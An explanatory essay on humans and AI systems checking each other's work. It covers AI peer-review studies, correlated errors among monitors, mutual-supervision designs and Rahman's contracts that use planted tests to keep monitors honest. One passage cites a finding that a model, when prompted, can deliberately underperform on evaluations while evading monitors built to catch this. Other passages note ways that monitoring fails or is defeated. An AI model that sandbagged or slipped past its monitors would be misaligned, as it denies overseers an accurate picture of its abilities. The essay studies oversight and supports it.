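# Mutual Monitoring Between Humans and AI Systems, and the Problem of Monitoring the Monitor

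## What mutual monitoring is and why the monitor also needs checking

In mutual monitoring, a person and an AI system each assess the other's work or reasoning and report on it. Most supervision of AI is one-way, with a person checking the AI's output. Checking in both directions can catch more, but it raises the question of who checks the checker, which economists asked about supervisors in firms well before anyone asked it about AI.

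An insurer might want to know what share of the claims its fraud filter flags are fraudulent. An analyst and an AI system work on the problem separately. The analyst starts with 10,000 claims, of which 1 percent, or 100, are fraudulent according to the latest audit. The filter flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 honest claims, or 495. So 90 of the 585 flagged claims, or 15.4 percent, are fraudulent. The AI system arrives at 15.5 percent.

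The analyst and the AI system then read each other's working. The analyst finds that the AI system took a fraud rate of 2 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent from an old audit, and that the errors in these outdated figures happened to cancel out (180 out of 1,160). The AI system points out that the analyst took the filter's 90 percent detection rate from the vendor's brochure, and that nobody at the insurer has confirmed it.

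A monitor is a person or system that assesses another's work or reasoning and reports on it, so both parties here are monitors. A judge is the person or model that gives the verdict after reading arguments or critiques. The head of claims is the judge if she reads both reviews and decides which figure goes into the budget. An answer key is a set of known correct answers for scoring an assessment. For the insurer, it would come from fully investigating all 585 flagged claims, which is the expense the estimate was meant to avoid.

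### What a monitor can assess

A monitor can check the answer, the steps that led to it, the confidence stated with it, or how well the monitored party knows its own limits. Work can easily be sound in one of these respects and faulty in another. In the insurer's case, anyone comparing only the answers would have approved the AI system's work, since 15.4 and 15.5 percent agree for any practical purpose. The fault was in the steps, and it would have produced a wrong answer as soon as the two old figures stopped cancelling each other out.

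Suppose the analyst says she is 70 percent sure and the AI system reports 99 percent. A single case cannot show whether either number is right, because confidence is judged by calibration, the match between how confident a party is and how often it is right. If the AI system is well calibrated, about 99 in 100 of the answers it gives at 99 percent confidence will be correct.

A system can be well calibrated without indicating which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If it attached "85 percent" to every answer and was right 85 percent of the time, its calibration would be perfect, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a confidence signal that varies between answers. An AI fact-checker rated 1,918 sentences from AI answers, up to 50 times each, and its confidence was the share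 of ratings that agreed with the most common one. Overall it was right 87.7 percent of the time, against 80.6 percent for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human raters 71.3 percent. Sending those sentences to the human raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The gain is small, and probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose their confidence cut-off on the same sentences they scored. Still, the AI system's confidence identified a group of sentences that people rated more accurately than it did.

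### The strain on one-way checking

One-way checking works as long as the person is good enough at finding the machine's faults and has the time to look. Both conditions are becoming harder to meet. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On a composite of correctness, significance and evidence, a reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The comparison may favor the AI reviewers because they could submit at most five criticisms a paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8, and a shorter list may leave out weaker points. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human did.

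AI can review papers faster than anyone can read them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the organisers of the AAAI-26 conference on AI produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers in under 24 hours.

People have never been especially reliable monitors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which investigators put nine significant errors into manuscripts of medical trials. Reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter of them found one or none. But AI has not overtaken people everywhere. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at reviews of instruction files for AI coding agents. In 109 of the 139 cases where a person and an AI reviewer had both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. AI reviewers focused on formatting and broken references,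 while people focused on missing, false or outdated content.

Overseeing AI will probably become harder. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews for the UK's AI Security Institute and concluded that present oversight methods depend on conditions that are likely to weaken unless developers act. One such condition is that today's models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. In its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute says existing techniques largely work well for today's systems, but warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the properties that oversight depends on.

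### Why a second AI system does not settle the matter

If another AI system does the checking, its judgments need checking too, as an October study of peer review illustrates. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, had GPT-5.5 compare reviews of 124 draft papers by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with well-paid expert reviews of the same papers. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI reviews overall in every pair.

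King and Worthington themselves give two reasons to doubt GPT-5.5's judgments. AI models can prefer text written by other AI models, and a fluent but generic review can score higher than it deserves. So they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and had three former journal editors judge ten of the pairs. The editors favoured the AI review 87 percent of the time, as Times Higher Education reported in *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. Much of the case for trusting the AI judge therefore comes from ten pairs that people read. In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave says he thinks the study overclaims. He adds that Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed his analysis when he gave it the paper, but this again raises the question of whether to trust an AI's judgment.

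A second AI system may fail on the same cases as the first. Mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. If two checkers each miss 30 errors in 100 and their misses are independent, only 9 errors will get past both, and about 3 will get past three such checkers. But if 7 of the 100 errors are undetectable by any checker of that type, adding more of these checkers will never reduce the number missed below 7.

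In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71. Pooling the output of all the systems brought the total to 93, so the other systems found 22 errors that the best one missed. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes, and none of the five families of remedy it tried made detection usable.

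Overlap is also much higher among AI reviewers than among people. Kim and colleagues put it at 21 percent for pairs of AI reviewers and 3 percent for pairs of humans. In the extreme case, two reviews come from the same AI system and amount to a single check. TecnoAndroid reports in *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* that an international journal sent the Italian epidemiologist Giovanni Tripepi two identical reviews of a manuscript, and he inferred that both referees had used the same AI system. The editor set the reviews aside and promised to look for new referees.

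### The regress and how to stop it

A monitor's report is useful only if the monitor is reliable, and an unchecked monitor may be lazy, mistaken, biased or colluding with the party it monitors. Appointing someone to check the monitor creates a monitoring chain, in which each new monitor checks the previous one. The same doubts apply to the last monitor, however long the chain is.

These doubts are all reasonable. A monitor's effort depends on what it expects to find. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer of AI-written drafts checked more when the experimenter told it that errors were more common. That is sensible unless the expectation is wrong. A well-formed report can also hide incompetence. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested two systems tuned for reviewing machine-learning papers, and they caught under 3 percent of the errors planted in papers in that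 field. Another system, Skepthical, caught roughly 70 percent of those planted in astrophysics papers. An editor who saw only the finished reviews might not have guessed that the gap was so large.

King and Worthington worried about bias in their AI judge. There is less evidence of collusion, but a capable AI system could at least get past a monitor without its help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its model Astra, when prompted to, can deliberately underperform on evaluations in ways that evade even monitors designed to catch this. The paper suggests that outside evaluators test developers' own monitors for how much of the AI systems' activity they cover and how reliably they flag harm, though someone would then have to vouch for the evaluators.

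There are five broad ways to bring the chain to an end:

- A trusted final judge has the last word, and the whole arrangement is then only as good as that judge.
- In a circle of checks nobody stands last, because every party's reports are open to review by another party in the circle.
- Planted tests are cases whose answer is secretly known, which someone slips into a monitor's workload to see whether it is doing its job.
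- Consistency between checkers treats the pattern of agreement and disagreement among several monitors as evidence of their reliability, which requires no answer key but does require that their errors not be too correlated.
- Rules that make errors cheap to expose let a weak judge rely on stronger parties, because a false claim gives an opponent something easy to point to.

### Scalable oversight, debate, consultancy and critique

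The vocabulary in this area is unsettled. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes even the shared terminology for monitoring deployed AI systems as still in its early stages. Four more terms are needed here.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean able to handle a large number of cases.

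In the debate procedure, two debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge. The hope is that the debaters will monitor each other, which would help the judge decide questions too hard for the judge to settle alone.

In consultancy, the comparison condition for debate, one adviser argues for one answer before a judge. That answer may be wrong, and no opponent shows where the argument fails.

A critique is a written assessment pointing out flaws in an answer or its reasoning. Critiques can be wrong too, and a critique of a critique assesses whether the first one is right.

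### Assessment without equal authority

Two parties can assess each other without having equal authority. The insurer's AI system found a real weakness in the analyst's work, but this does not entitle it to approve the budget. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human oversight as monitoring a system, detecting risks or failures, and intervening when necessary. A party can monitor and detect problems without having the power to intervene.

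Bridgers, Jain and colleagues sketch an arrangement of this sort in an online exchange about their research. People answer and deliberate over a series of questions, and an AI system turns the results into a draft constitution, a set of principles for an AI to follow. The people then criticise the draft. Where their criticisms contradict each other or what they said earlier, the AI system may push back, and they have to re-examine their reasoning. They still decide whether the constitution is acceptable. A commenter objected that an AI good enough at prediction could forecast their verdict, making the meeting unnecessary. Bridgers and colleagues asked in reply how anyone would know that the forecasts were accurate. Checking would require some human input, both at first and again later, since values change and systems drift.

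A party with authority may still not act on what it notices. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI judge's ratings, some with planted errors. They agreed less with the planted errors than with the correct output (2.73 against 3.85 on average), yet they revised their own ratings about as rarely in both cases, 21 percent of the time after an error and 17 percent after correct output. Keeping one's own rating is often the right response to a bad suggestion, but it is harder to defend when the suggestion was good.

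### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence about mutual monitoring comes from theory, experiments and field records, which are useful for different questions. Theory shows what is possible under certain assumptions. For example, a proof that honest debaters can win applies to judges and debaters who behave as the proof assumes, and researchers still have to find out whether real ones do.

Experiments show effects on the tasks researchers choose. Litvak planted the errors himself, so he could count exactly how many each system caught. But he did not measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely his errors resemble those in ordinary papers.

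Field records show what happens in use, but usually without known correct answers to compare against. After the AAAI-26 pilot, an optional survey drew 5,834 responses. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey is good evidence of what the people involved thought of the reviews, but it cannot measure how many errors both the AI and human reviewers missed.

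## Designs in which people and AI systems check each other

The most detailed proposal for checking in both directions comes from academic peer review. *Position: Peer Review Demands AI–Human Mutual Supervision* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes that humans and AI systems both write reviews and that each side score the other's, because both have failings as reviewers. Human reviewers have too many papers to read, and some are careless or compete with the authors they judge. AI reviewers misread formulas, invent citations and tend to score papers more generously than people do.

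They doubt that reforms involving only people would be enough. If reviewers had to sign their reviews, authors could retaliate when they later reviewed those reviewers' papers, and a conference that paid for reviews could end up paying for biased ones. They let an AI system supervise people because it has no competing paper and no career that an angry author could damage.

### Mutual supervision in peer review

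In phase 1, an AI model reads the paper and writes a structured review of its strengths, weaknesses, correctness, novelty and clarity. The review includes no score, because a score could sway its readers. Several human supervisors, who need not be experts, then read the AI review and may also skim the paper. Each supervisor independently scores the paper and explains where they agree or disagree with the AI review and what it left out.

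In phase 2, several people read the paper and write full reviews without scores. For each review, the AI system infers the score the text implies, gives its reasons and flags any faults. Wang and colleagues list seven faults: a review can be too harsh, too gentle, unconfident, superficial, inaccurate, subjective or misguided. For example, a review that rejects a paper over typos is too harsh, and one that says the paper lacks an experiment it contains is inaccurate.

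Nobody working on one phase sees the results of the other, and the people and the AI system never score their own text. Everything then goes to the programme chairs, who run the conference, and the area chairs, senior academics who weigh each paper's reviews and recommend acceptance or rejection. The chairs can be more confident in the decision if the two phases agree, but if they diverge, the area chair should look more closely and can give less weight to a heavily flagged review.

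Authors reply to the human reviews as usual, but have to answer only the AI comments that a human supervisor considers relevant. Reviewers who change their minds drastically after the reply must explain why, and the AI system can assess the final reviews again.

The phases are less independent than this blinding suggests. The phase 1 supervisors all read the same AI review, and the model that wrote it may also do the scoring in phase 2. If that model underrates some kind of flaw, the supervisors may never learn of it and the phase 2 scores may give it too little weight, so the errors in the phases would be correlated.

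### A trial on one paper

Wang and colleagues tried the design on one paper that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had rejected in 2025. They chose it because its reviewers had disagreed, with scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a scale where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above. Four newly recruited people acted as the phase 1 supervisors. For phase 2, Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.1 the text of the four original reviews without the scores. An experienced area chair then read the results and made a recommendation.

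The new supervisors gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. ChatGPT inferred 6, 8, 6 and 8 from the original reviews. The average of all eight scores was 6.125, up from 5.75 in the original process. The area chair recommended rejection, as ICLR had.

The people who read the AI review gave an average score of 5.25, while in the other phase the AI system's scores for the human reviews averaged 7, so the whole rise in the overall average came from the AI system. Wang and colleagues expect the AI system to be uniformly generous across submissions, which would let organisers correct for it by adjusting the prompt. A single paper can't settle that, but ChatGPT's generosity was uneven within this one. It added three points to the harshest review, two to a very short one, and none to the other two.

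It is unclear whether the 3 should have been a 6. ChatGPT flagged that review as superficial, inaccurate and misguided, which would be a valuable warning if true. But the model may score more leniently than people do, and Wang and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right. The original scores also date from after the authors' reply, so they may reflect discussion that isn't in the review text. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models were poor at inferring scores from review text alone, especially from long reviews. Giving the model the paper as well would help, but it would then be reviewing the paper instead of supervising the reviewer.

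In Phase 1, Wang and colleagues expect a misleading AI review to show up as disagreement among the human supervisors, but the four supervisors hardly disagreed. The researchers suspect this was because all four relied on the same long list of strengths and weaknesses, which made a middling score feel safest. If so, giving every supervisor the same review suppresses the disagreement that is meant to reveal its faults.

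Two of the four supervisors never opened the paper. They could judge whether the AI review made sense, but they had little chance of noticing what it had missed. Results from Litvak's planted errors suggest that AI reviewers also have the most trouble detecting missing information.

All four supervisors found the task easier than an ordinary review. Three thought it improved their assessments. The fourth, who had read the paper, thought it made theirs worse and worried that the AI review was biased and lacked depth. The area chair noticed no clear change in difficulty or quality.

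Wang and colleagues also had ChatGPT supervise its own review, which the design forbids. It gave the paper an 8 and raised no flags, although it had flagged all four human reviews. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (October 2026) reports the same trial and treats this result as another reason to separate writing reviews from scrutinising them. The separation is sensible, but this result is weak evidence for it. ChatGPT had also inferred an 8 from two of the human reviews, so the score doesn't show that it favours its own work. The absence of flags is more suspicious, though a long, structured review may actually contain fewer of the seven faults.

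The promised saving in labour is an assumption too. Wang and colleagues count a full review as one unit of work and scoring an AI review as half a unit. For 100 papers with four human reviewers each, the usual process takes 400 units. In their design, two supervisors per paper use 100 units in phase 1. Half the papers go on to phase 2, where two full reviews per paper take another 100 units, for a total of 200.

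This halving depends on phase 1 eliminating half the papers. Those papers are eliminated on the basis of one AI review and the scores of two people who may not be experts, and they never get a human-written review. If every paper went through both phases, the total would be 300 units, which is what Wang and colleagues calculate for replacing one of the four human reviewers with an AI system.

Wang and colleagues call their trial a toy example that neither validates their AI reviewer nor shows that the framework reliably improves peer review. They suggest that conferences begin with phase 2 alone, as advice to the chairs. The nearest large-scale test is ICLR's randomised trial of AI feedback, which went to reviewers rather than chairs.

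Testing the AI supervisor properly would require reviews that are known to be bad. Conference records contain few reliable examples, because committees seldom throw out a review for being too harsh or too gentle. Researchers could generate biased reviews, but Wang and colleagues admit that nobody can reliably confirm that such a review is biased and not merely strict.

### Human-Under-Test

Wang and colleagues have the AI system check a person's finished review. Casadei, Delnevo and Mirri (2025) propose that the AI system check the person throughout a project, much as engineers test software, in *Human-Under-Test and Continual Bidirectional Assessment for Co-development of Human-AI Systems*.

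In one model, a user and an AI agent work together on something with many steps, such as a software project. The true state of the project is S = (U, Ag, G, Ctx, P), which stands for the user, the agent, the goals, the context and the process, including its logs, outputs and plans. Neither party has direct access to all of S, so each has its own picture of it, which may differ from the truth and from the other's. Both can inspect the project's outputs, but each can only estimate what the other knows or intends. The agent can use tests to improve its estimate of the user.

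The user first gets a realistic idea of what the AI agent can do. The system then divides the work into subtasks and estimates the user's skill at each one, and at working with AI in general. During the work, the system logs the user's actions, infers the reasoning behind them and simulates how the user might reason next, looking for biases and blind spots. It also asks targeted questions. When it detects a misconception, it offers a warning, a hint or a question that prompts the user to think again. The system uses the results to update its estimates of the user's skill and of the AI agent's ability to help. These estimates determine what it tests next and how much help it offers.

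The tests are named after those used in software engineering. A unit test checks one small piece of knowledge, such as whether the insurer's analyst knows how many honest claims the fraud filter flags. A regression test checks later whether she still knows it. An integration test checks how she works with the AI agent or another tool. In a black-box test, the agent considers only her inputs and outputs, while in a white-box test it also tries to work out her beliefs and intentions, such as why she trusted the vendor's brochure.

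Casadei and colleagues give much less attention to how the user checks the agent. They concentrate on evaluating the person because most research already evaluates the AI. Their framework keeps an estimate of how well the agent adapts its help, but it has no comparable set of tests for the user to run on the agent.

A software test needs an expected result, and a test of a person often has no clear source for one. Casadei and colleagues suggest checking the user's understanding against shared requirements and known facts, which works where such facts exist. They also suggest assessing whether the user complies with the AI agent's own mental model, but a user who was right would fail that test whenever the agent was wrong.

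Casadei and colleagues report no experiment, but they acknowledge several of these difficulties. They call terms such as "failure" and "defect" ethically troubling when applied to people, and ask how testing could respect privacy and avoid pestering the user. Their open questions include "Who evaluates the evaluators?"

### Monitoring between teammates

Research on human teams offers an older model of two-way checking. *Is there a "Big Five" in Teamwork?* (Salas, Sims and Burke, 2005) reviewed two decades of team research and named five core components of teamwork: leadership, mutual performance monitoring, backup behavior, adaptability and team orientation.

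In mutual performance monitoring, team members keep track of each other's work while doing their own, to catch mistakes early. Backup behavior means anticipating what a teammate needs and helping, for instance by taking over part of an overloaded colleague's work. Salas and colleagues propose that monitoring improves a team's results through the backup it leads to, as when a worker on an assembly line notices a loose screw and someone tightens it.

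They also propose that monitoring works only if team members share an understanding of the task and of who is responsible for what, since otherwise they can't tell a mistake from a legitimate choice. Team members also need to trust each other, or they will see monitoring as colleagues checking up on them and react badly to feedback.

Salas and colleagues offered these claims as propositions for future research. The relative importance of the five components and three supporting factors is still open to question. *Transcranial Electrical Stimulation Offers the Possibility of Improving Teamwork Among Military Pilots*, a review, cites a study that ranked mutual performance monitoring first among them and backup behavior last. That ranking is hard to explain if monitoring helps teams through backup behavior.

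Human-autonomy teaming applies these ideas to teams of people and autonomous machines. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's mental workload, so that the machine could detect when the person was struggling and adapt its assistance. The machine can act as a teammate or as a coach that oversees the team, for example by following the dialogue between two fighter pilots. Such monitoring resembles backup behavior, but it detects strain rather than faulty reasoning, so an analyst who calmly took a detection rate from a brochure would probably not trigger it.

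The two conditions may be harder to meet when one teammate is a machine. In *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues review the research and conclude that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. They write that human-AI teams often underperform, partly because of poor mutual understanding.

Part of the effect may not depend on the AI's abilities. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams outperformed teams with an "AI" member that a human expert secretly controlled, though the difference was not significant on easy tasks. Since the hidden teammate was an expert, a lack of skill can't explain the gap on the harder tasks.

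However, people don't reject all AI feedback. *tAIfa* (2025) describes a system that gives feedback to human teams. Many participants valued its speed and objectivity, but most were neutral on whether it was better than a human manager.

It is hard to measure whether teammates are monitoring each other, because, as Salas and colleagues point out, a careful monitor looks the same as an inattentive one when there are no errors to correct. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025) includes questionnaire items such as "Staff monitor each other's performance" among its possible measures. The answers would record what people believe happens in their team, while a planted error would show whether anyone catches an actual mistake.

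### Separate work or shared reasoning

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) distinguishes supervisory control, in which a person oversees the system, from teaming. Designers of two-way checks face a similar choice. Wang and colleagues keep people and AI apart, while Salas and colleagues want teammates to share as much understanding as possible.

The case for separation is that agreement means little if one party has copied the other. The narrow range of scores in phase 1 shows how easily one text could influence several readers. Such influence can also do harm. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that bad AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse. An expert who forms a judgment before seeing the prediction at least has something to compare it with.

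The case for sharing is that a monitor with too little information can't find many problems. The insurer's analyst discovered the outdated fraud rate only by reading the AI system's working. In the peer-review trial, the supervisors who skipped the paper lacked the information to notice an omission.

*Rationalize* (2026) extends the collaborative approach by proposing a shared reasoning space that the person and the AI system both revise as their goals, interpretations and judgments change. The interface could show how each of these has developed, helping people notice when the AI's influence has been useful, misleading or excessive. It could also reveal disagreements early enough to discuss them. This works only if the displayed reasoning is what actually produced the AI system's answers. Also, if the person and the AI system have built an argument together, their agreement on its conclusion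 is weak evidence that it is right.

People and AI systems can combine the two approaches by working separately and sharing their work afterwards. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation tool in which reviewers must finish their own assessment before they see the AI system's. The tool then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, the AI system supplies its justification, excerpts from the document and the relevant policy clauses, and the reviewer can flag faulty reasoning. This keeps the AI system from influencing the reviewer's first judgment and still lets the reviewer check its steps properly. However, a person has to evaluate every document in full, which takes up much of the time that AI might otherwise save.

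This order seems better than either pure approach for self-contained work, such as reviewing a paper. It suits continuous work less well. For example, two pilots can't each fly the mission separately and compare results afterwards, so they have to monitor each other with whatever shared understanding they have.

### Where each design leaves the last check

*Human AI teaming co learning in military operations* proposes that people and AI agents exchange feedback throughout a military operation, with several layers of oversight. The AI agents would have more or less freedom to act depending on conditions such as the state of the mission and the system's confidence.

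The table compares this proposal with the others. Its last column shows how far each design deals with the regress.

| Design | Who assesses whom | What they assess | Who acts on the result | Who checks the final decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual supervision (Wang and colleagues) | People assess AI reviews, and an AI system assesses human reviews | The quality of the reviews and the merit of the paper | Area chairs | Nobody has this task |
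| Human-Under-Test (Casadei and colleagues) | Mainly the AI agent assesses the user | The user's knowledge, behaviour and reasoning | The user, after hints from the agent | An open question |
| Mutual performance monitoring (Salas and colleagues) | Teammates assess each other | Mistakes, lapses and overload | Any teammate who can help | Other teammates, if they dare to challenge the leader |
| Shared reasoning space (*Rationalize*) | The person and the AI system examine shared reasoning | Goals, evidence and judgments | Both, by revising the reasoning | Mostly the person's own reflection |
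| Independent evaluation first (*DOCUEVAL*) | The reviewer assesses the AI system, and the comparison exposes differences | The document and the AI system's reasons | The reviewer | The oversight step assigns nobody |
| Military co-learning (*Human AI teaming co learning in military operations*) | People and AI agents give each other feedback | Performance as conditions change | People and AI agents, by adapting | Further layers of oversight |

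In the peer-review design, area chairs see every score and flag and decide how much each one counts. Programme chairs receive the same material, but nobody has the job of assessing an area chair's judgment. Wang and colleagues leave open how area chairs should respond when the human and AI assessments diverge, so a biased chair could always cite whichever phase supported the decision they wanted. In the trial, the area chair recommended rejection even though the average score had risen above the threshold. That recommendation may well have been correct, but the design had no way of detecting a mistake.

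Other designs have a less obvious gap, where an unchecked judgment affects later work as well as the decision at hand. *DOCUEVAL*'s tool uses reviewers' flags to improve future evaluations, so a reviewer who wrongly flags sound reasoning may teach the system a mistake. In the military proposal, an overconfident system could gain more freedom to act just when it needs closer supervision.

Human teams have a partial remedy, which is for members to speak up. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* includes questionnaire items on whether staff advocate for patients against the opinion of a senior colleague and whether they press a safety concern until they are sure someone has heard it. A conference could similarly let a reviewer or the AI system object when an area chair's recommendation ignored a serious point in the reviews, and require a programme chair to answer the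 objection. The area chair, who is now the last check, would then be checked in turn by the reviewers and the AI system, although the programme chair would still need a reason to take their objections seriously.

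## Economic theory: how to pay and test a monitor

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife, since he can't trust them either. Some five centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. The economist Hurwicz's Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), compares the two views. If Juvenal is right, every guard needs another guard, but Hurwicz observed that the supply of guards is limited.

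Hurwicz was more hopeful than Juvenal because people do enforce many rules reasonably well. Some enforcement needs no guard, as when a device slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some guardians, whom Hurwicz called "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption. He thought they were rare but did exist. Voters can also dismiss an official who tolerates corrupt subordinates. Ambition can help too, as in an agency Hurwicz described whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher officials, many of them hoping for promotion, set up a sting operation.

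Hurwicz also suggested arranging the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Every guard is watched, so three are enough. The arrangement depends on Hurwicz's condition that watching a person succeeds in making him honest. But each guard has a reason to watch only if another guard is watching him, so a circle in which nobody watches could last just as long as one in which everybody does.

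In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz examined what would motivate a monitor to do the job well. When people work as a team and share the proceeds, anyone who works harder does all the extra work but receives only part of the benefit, so each is tempted to shirk. The firm can hire a monitor, but the monitor may shirk too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed that the monitor keep whatever is left after everyone else is paid, and so lose money by letting others shirk.

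In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (working paper 2010; *American Economic Review* 2012), Rahman objects that this owner also pays the wages. If wages depend on the owner's report of how hard people worked, the owner saves money by reporting that they shirked. Rahman's argument is about people who won't meet again. In a longer relationship, the threat of losing a worker's future cooperation may restrain the owner.

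### A contract that tests the monitor

Rahman's alternative starts with the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to count the till herself. She pays Bob to count it every night and report any mismatch with the bills. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count the money. If she pays a bonus for every mismatch he reports, he can report one each night without opening the till. A bonus for reporting no mismatch fails in the same way.

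Earlier economists had recommended flat pay for monitors whose observations nobody else could verify, because a monitor whose pay doesn't depend on what they report may as well be honest. Rahman points out that this fails if monitoring takes any effort.

He proposes that Ann sometimes secretly take money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

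This deal works as intended only if nothing else causes a shortage. If a waiter gave a customer too much change on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob would lose his wage for telling the truth. An employer who uses planted tests has a similar problem, because she knows the right answer for the planted cases but often not for the others. The insurer could slip invented fraudulent claims into a reviewer's workload and count how many the reviewer flags. But a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score, so the insurer would also need to include some claims it knew were honest.

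In Rahman's formal model, an owner pays a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Working costs Friday 1, and looking costs Robinson 1. The owner secretly tells Friday either to work or to shirk. If Robinson looks, he sees what Friday did; otherwise, he learns nothing.

Suppose the owner tells Friday to work with probability 0.9. She pays Robinson 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for reporting work when she had told Friday to work. She pays him 1/0.1, or 10, for reporting shirking when she had told Friday to shirk. A report that doesn't match her instruction earns nothing. If Friday obeys, Robinson's choices compare as follows on average:

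| Robinson's choice | Pay from cases where Friday works | Pay from cases where Friday shirks | Effort saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look and tell the truth | 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Don't look, always report work | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Don't look, always report shirking | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Looking yields 2 and not looking yields 1 + 1 = 2, so Robinson is willing to look but gains nothing by it. Doubling both payments makes looking the better choice, because it then yields 4 and not looking yields 3. The payment for reporting shirking has to be large because the chance to earn it is rare. If it were only 5, its average value would be 0.5, and Robinson would do better to report work every time and save the effort.

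Friday gets paid only if the owner told him to work and Robinson looks and confirms that he did. Friday never knows when Robinson is looking. If the owner has Robinson look one time in five, she pays Friday 5 for each confirmation, which averages 1 and compensates him for the effort of working.

The owner would like to test rarely, since Friday produces less when told to shirk. But rarer tests require larger payments to Robinson. If the owner tells Friday to shirk 1 percent of the time, Robinson must earn 100 for catching it, and at 0.1 percent he must earn 1,000. An owner who can pay at most 20 under this contract has to plant shirking at least 5 percent of the time. She can't stop testing, because Robinson would then know that Friday always works and wouldn't need to look. Rahman suggests a test that sacrifices less output, in which the owner occasionally tells Friday to do something harmless,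 such as changing the colour of his socks.

Employers and agencies already use tests of this kind. Airport security managers superimpose images of bombs on the X-ray screens that inspectors watch. Police departments have had investigators drop wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers turn them in with all the cash. Retailers send mystery shoppers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has mixed images of known quality into the work of people who check image quality. Researchers also plant errors to measure how good AI reviewers are, though the results usually don't affect a reviewer's pay or training.

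### What the contract can and can't control

Rahman also answers the regress. Suppose Robinson finds a lazier way of monitoring. If it changes what he reports in some situation, the owner can discourage it by occasionally creating that situation and paying him according to what he reports. If it never changes his reports, it catches Friday's shirking just as well, and nobody needs to prevent it. Robinson might then find a still lazier method, but he has finitely many options, so he must eventually reach one that he can't profitably replace without the owner being able to detect the change.

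The owner's honesty matters too, because she reports afterwards what she told Friday to do. Rahman describes a version with a second worker, Saturday, in which Robinson and the workers pay each other and the payments always sum to zero. The owner spends nothing, so she has no reason to misstate her instructions.

Payment cannot make a monitor detect what it is unable to see. In another of Rahman's examples, Friday can play solitaire, which looks exactly like work to Robinson. Friday will work only if Robinson sometimes looks, but whenever Robinson might look, solitaire earns Friday at least as much as work and is less tiring. So Friday never works, whatever the owner pays. The seven omissions that every AI system missed in Litvak's study of peer review would pose a similar problem if those systems were the monitors.

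The contract also depends on Friday keeping his instructions secret. If he tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do, Robinson can give the matching report without looking. Robinson then earns an average of 2 in pay and saves 1 in effort, for a total of 3 instead of the 2 he gets by looking and reporting honestly. Friday can also benefit when the owner has told him to work, because he can shirk while Robinson reports that he worked, and get 2 instead of 1.

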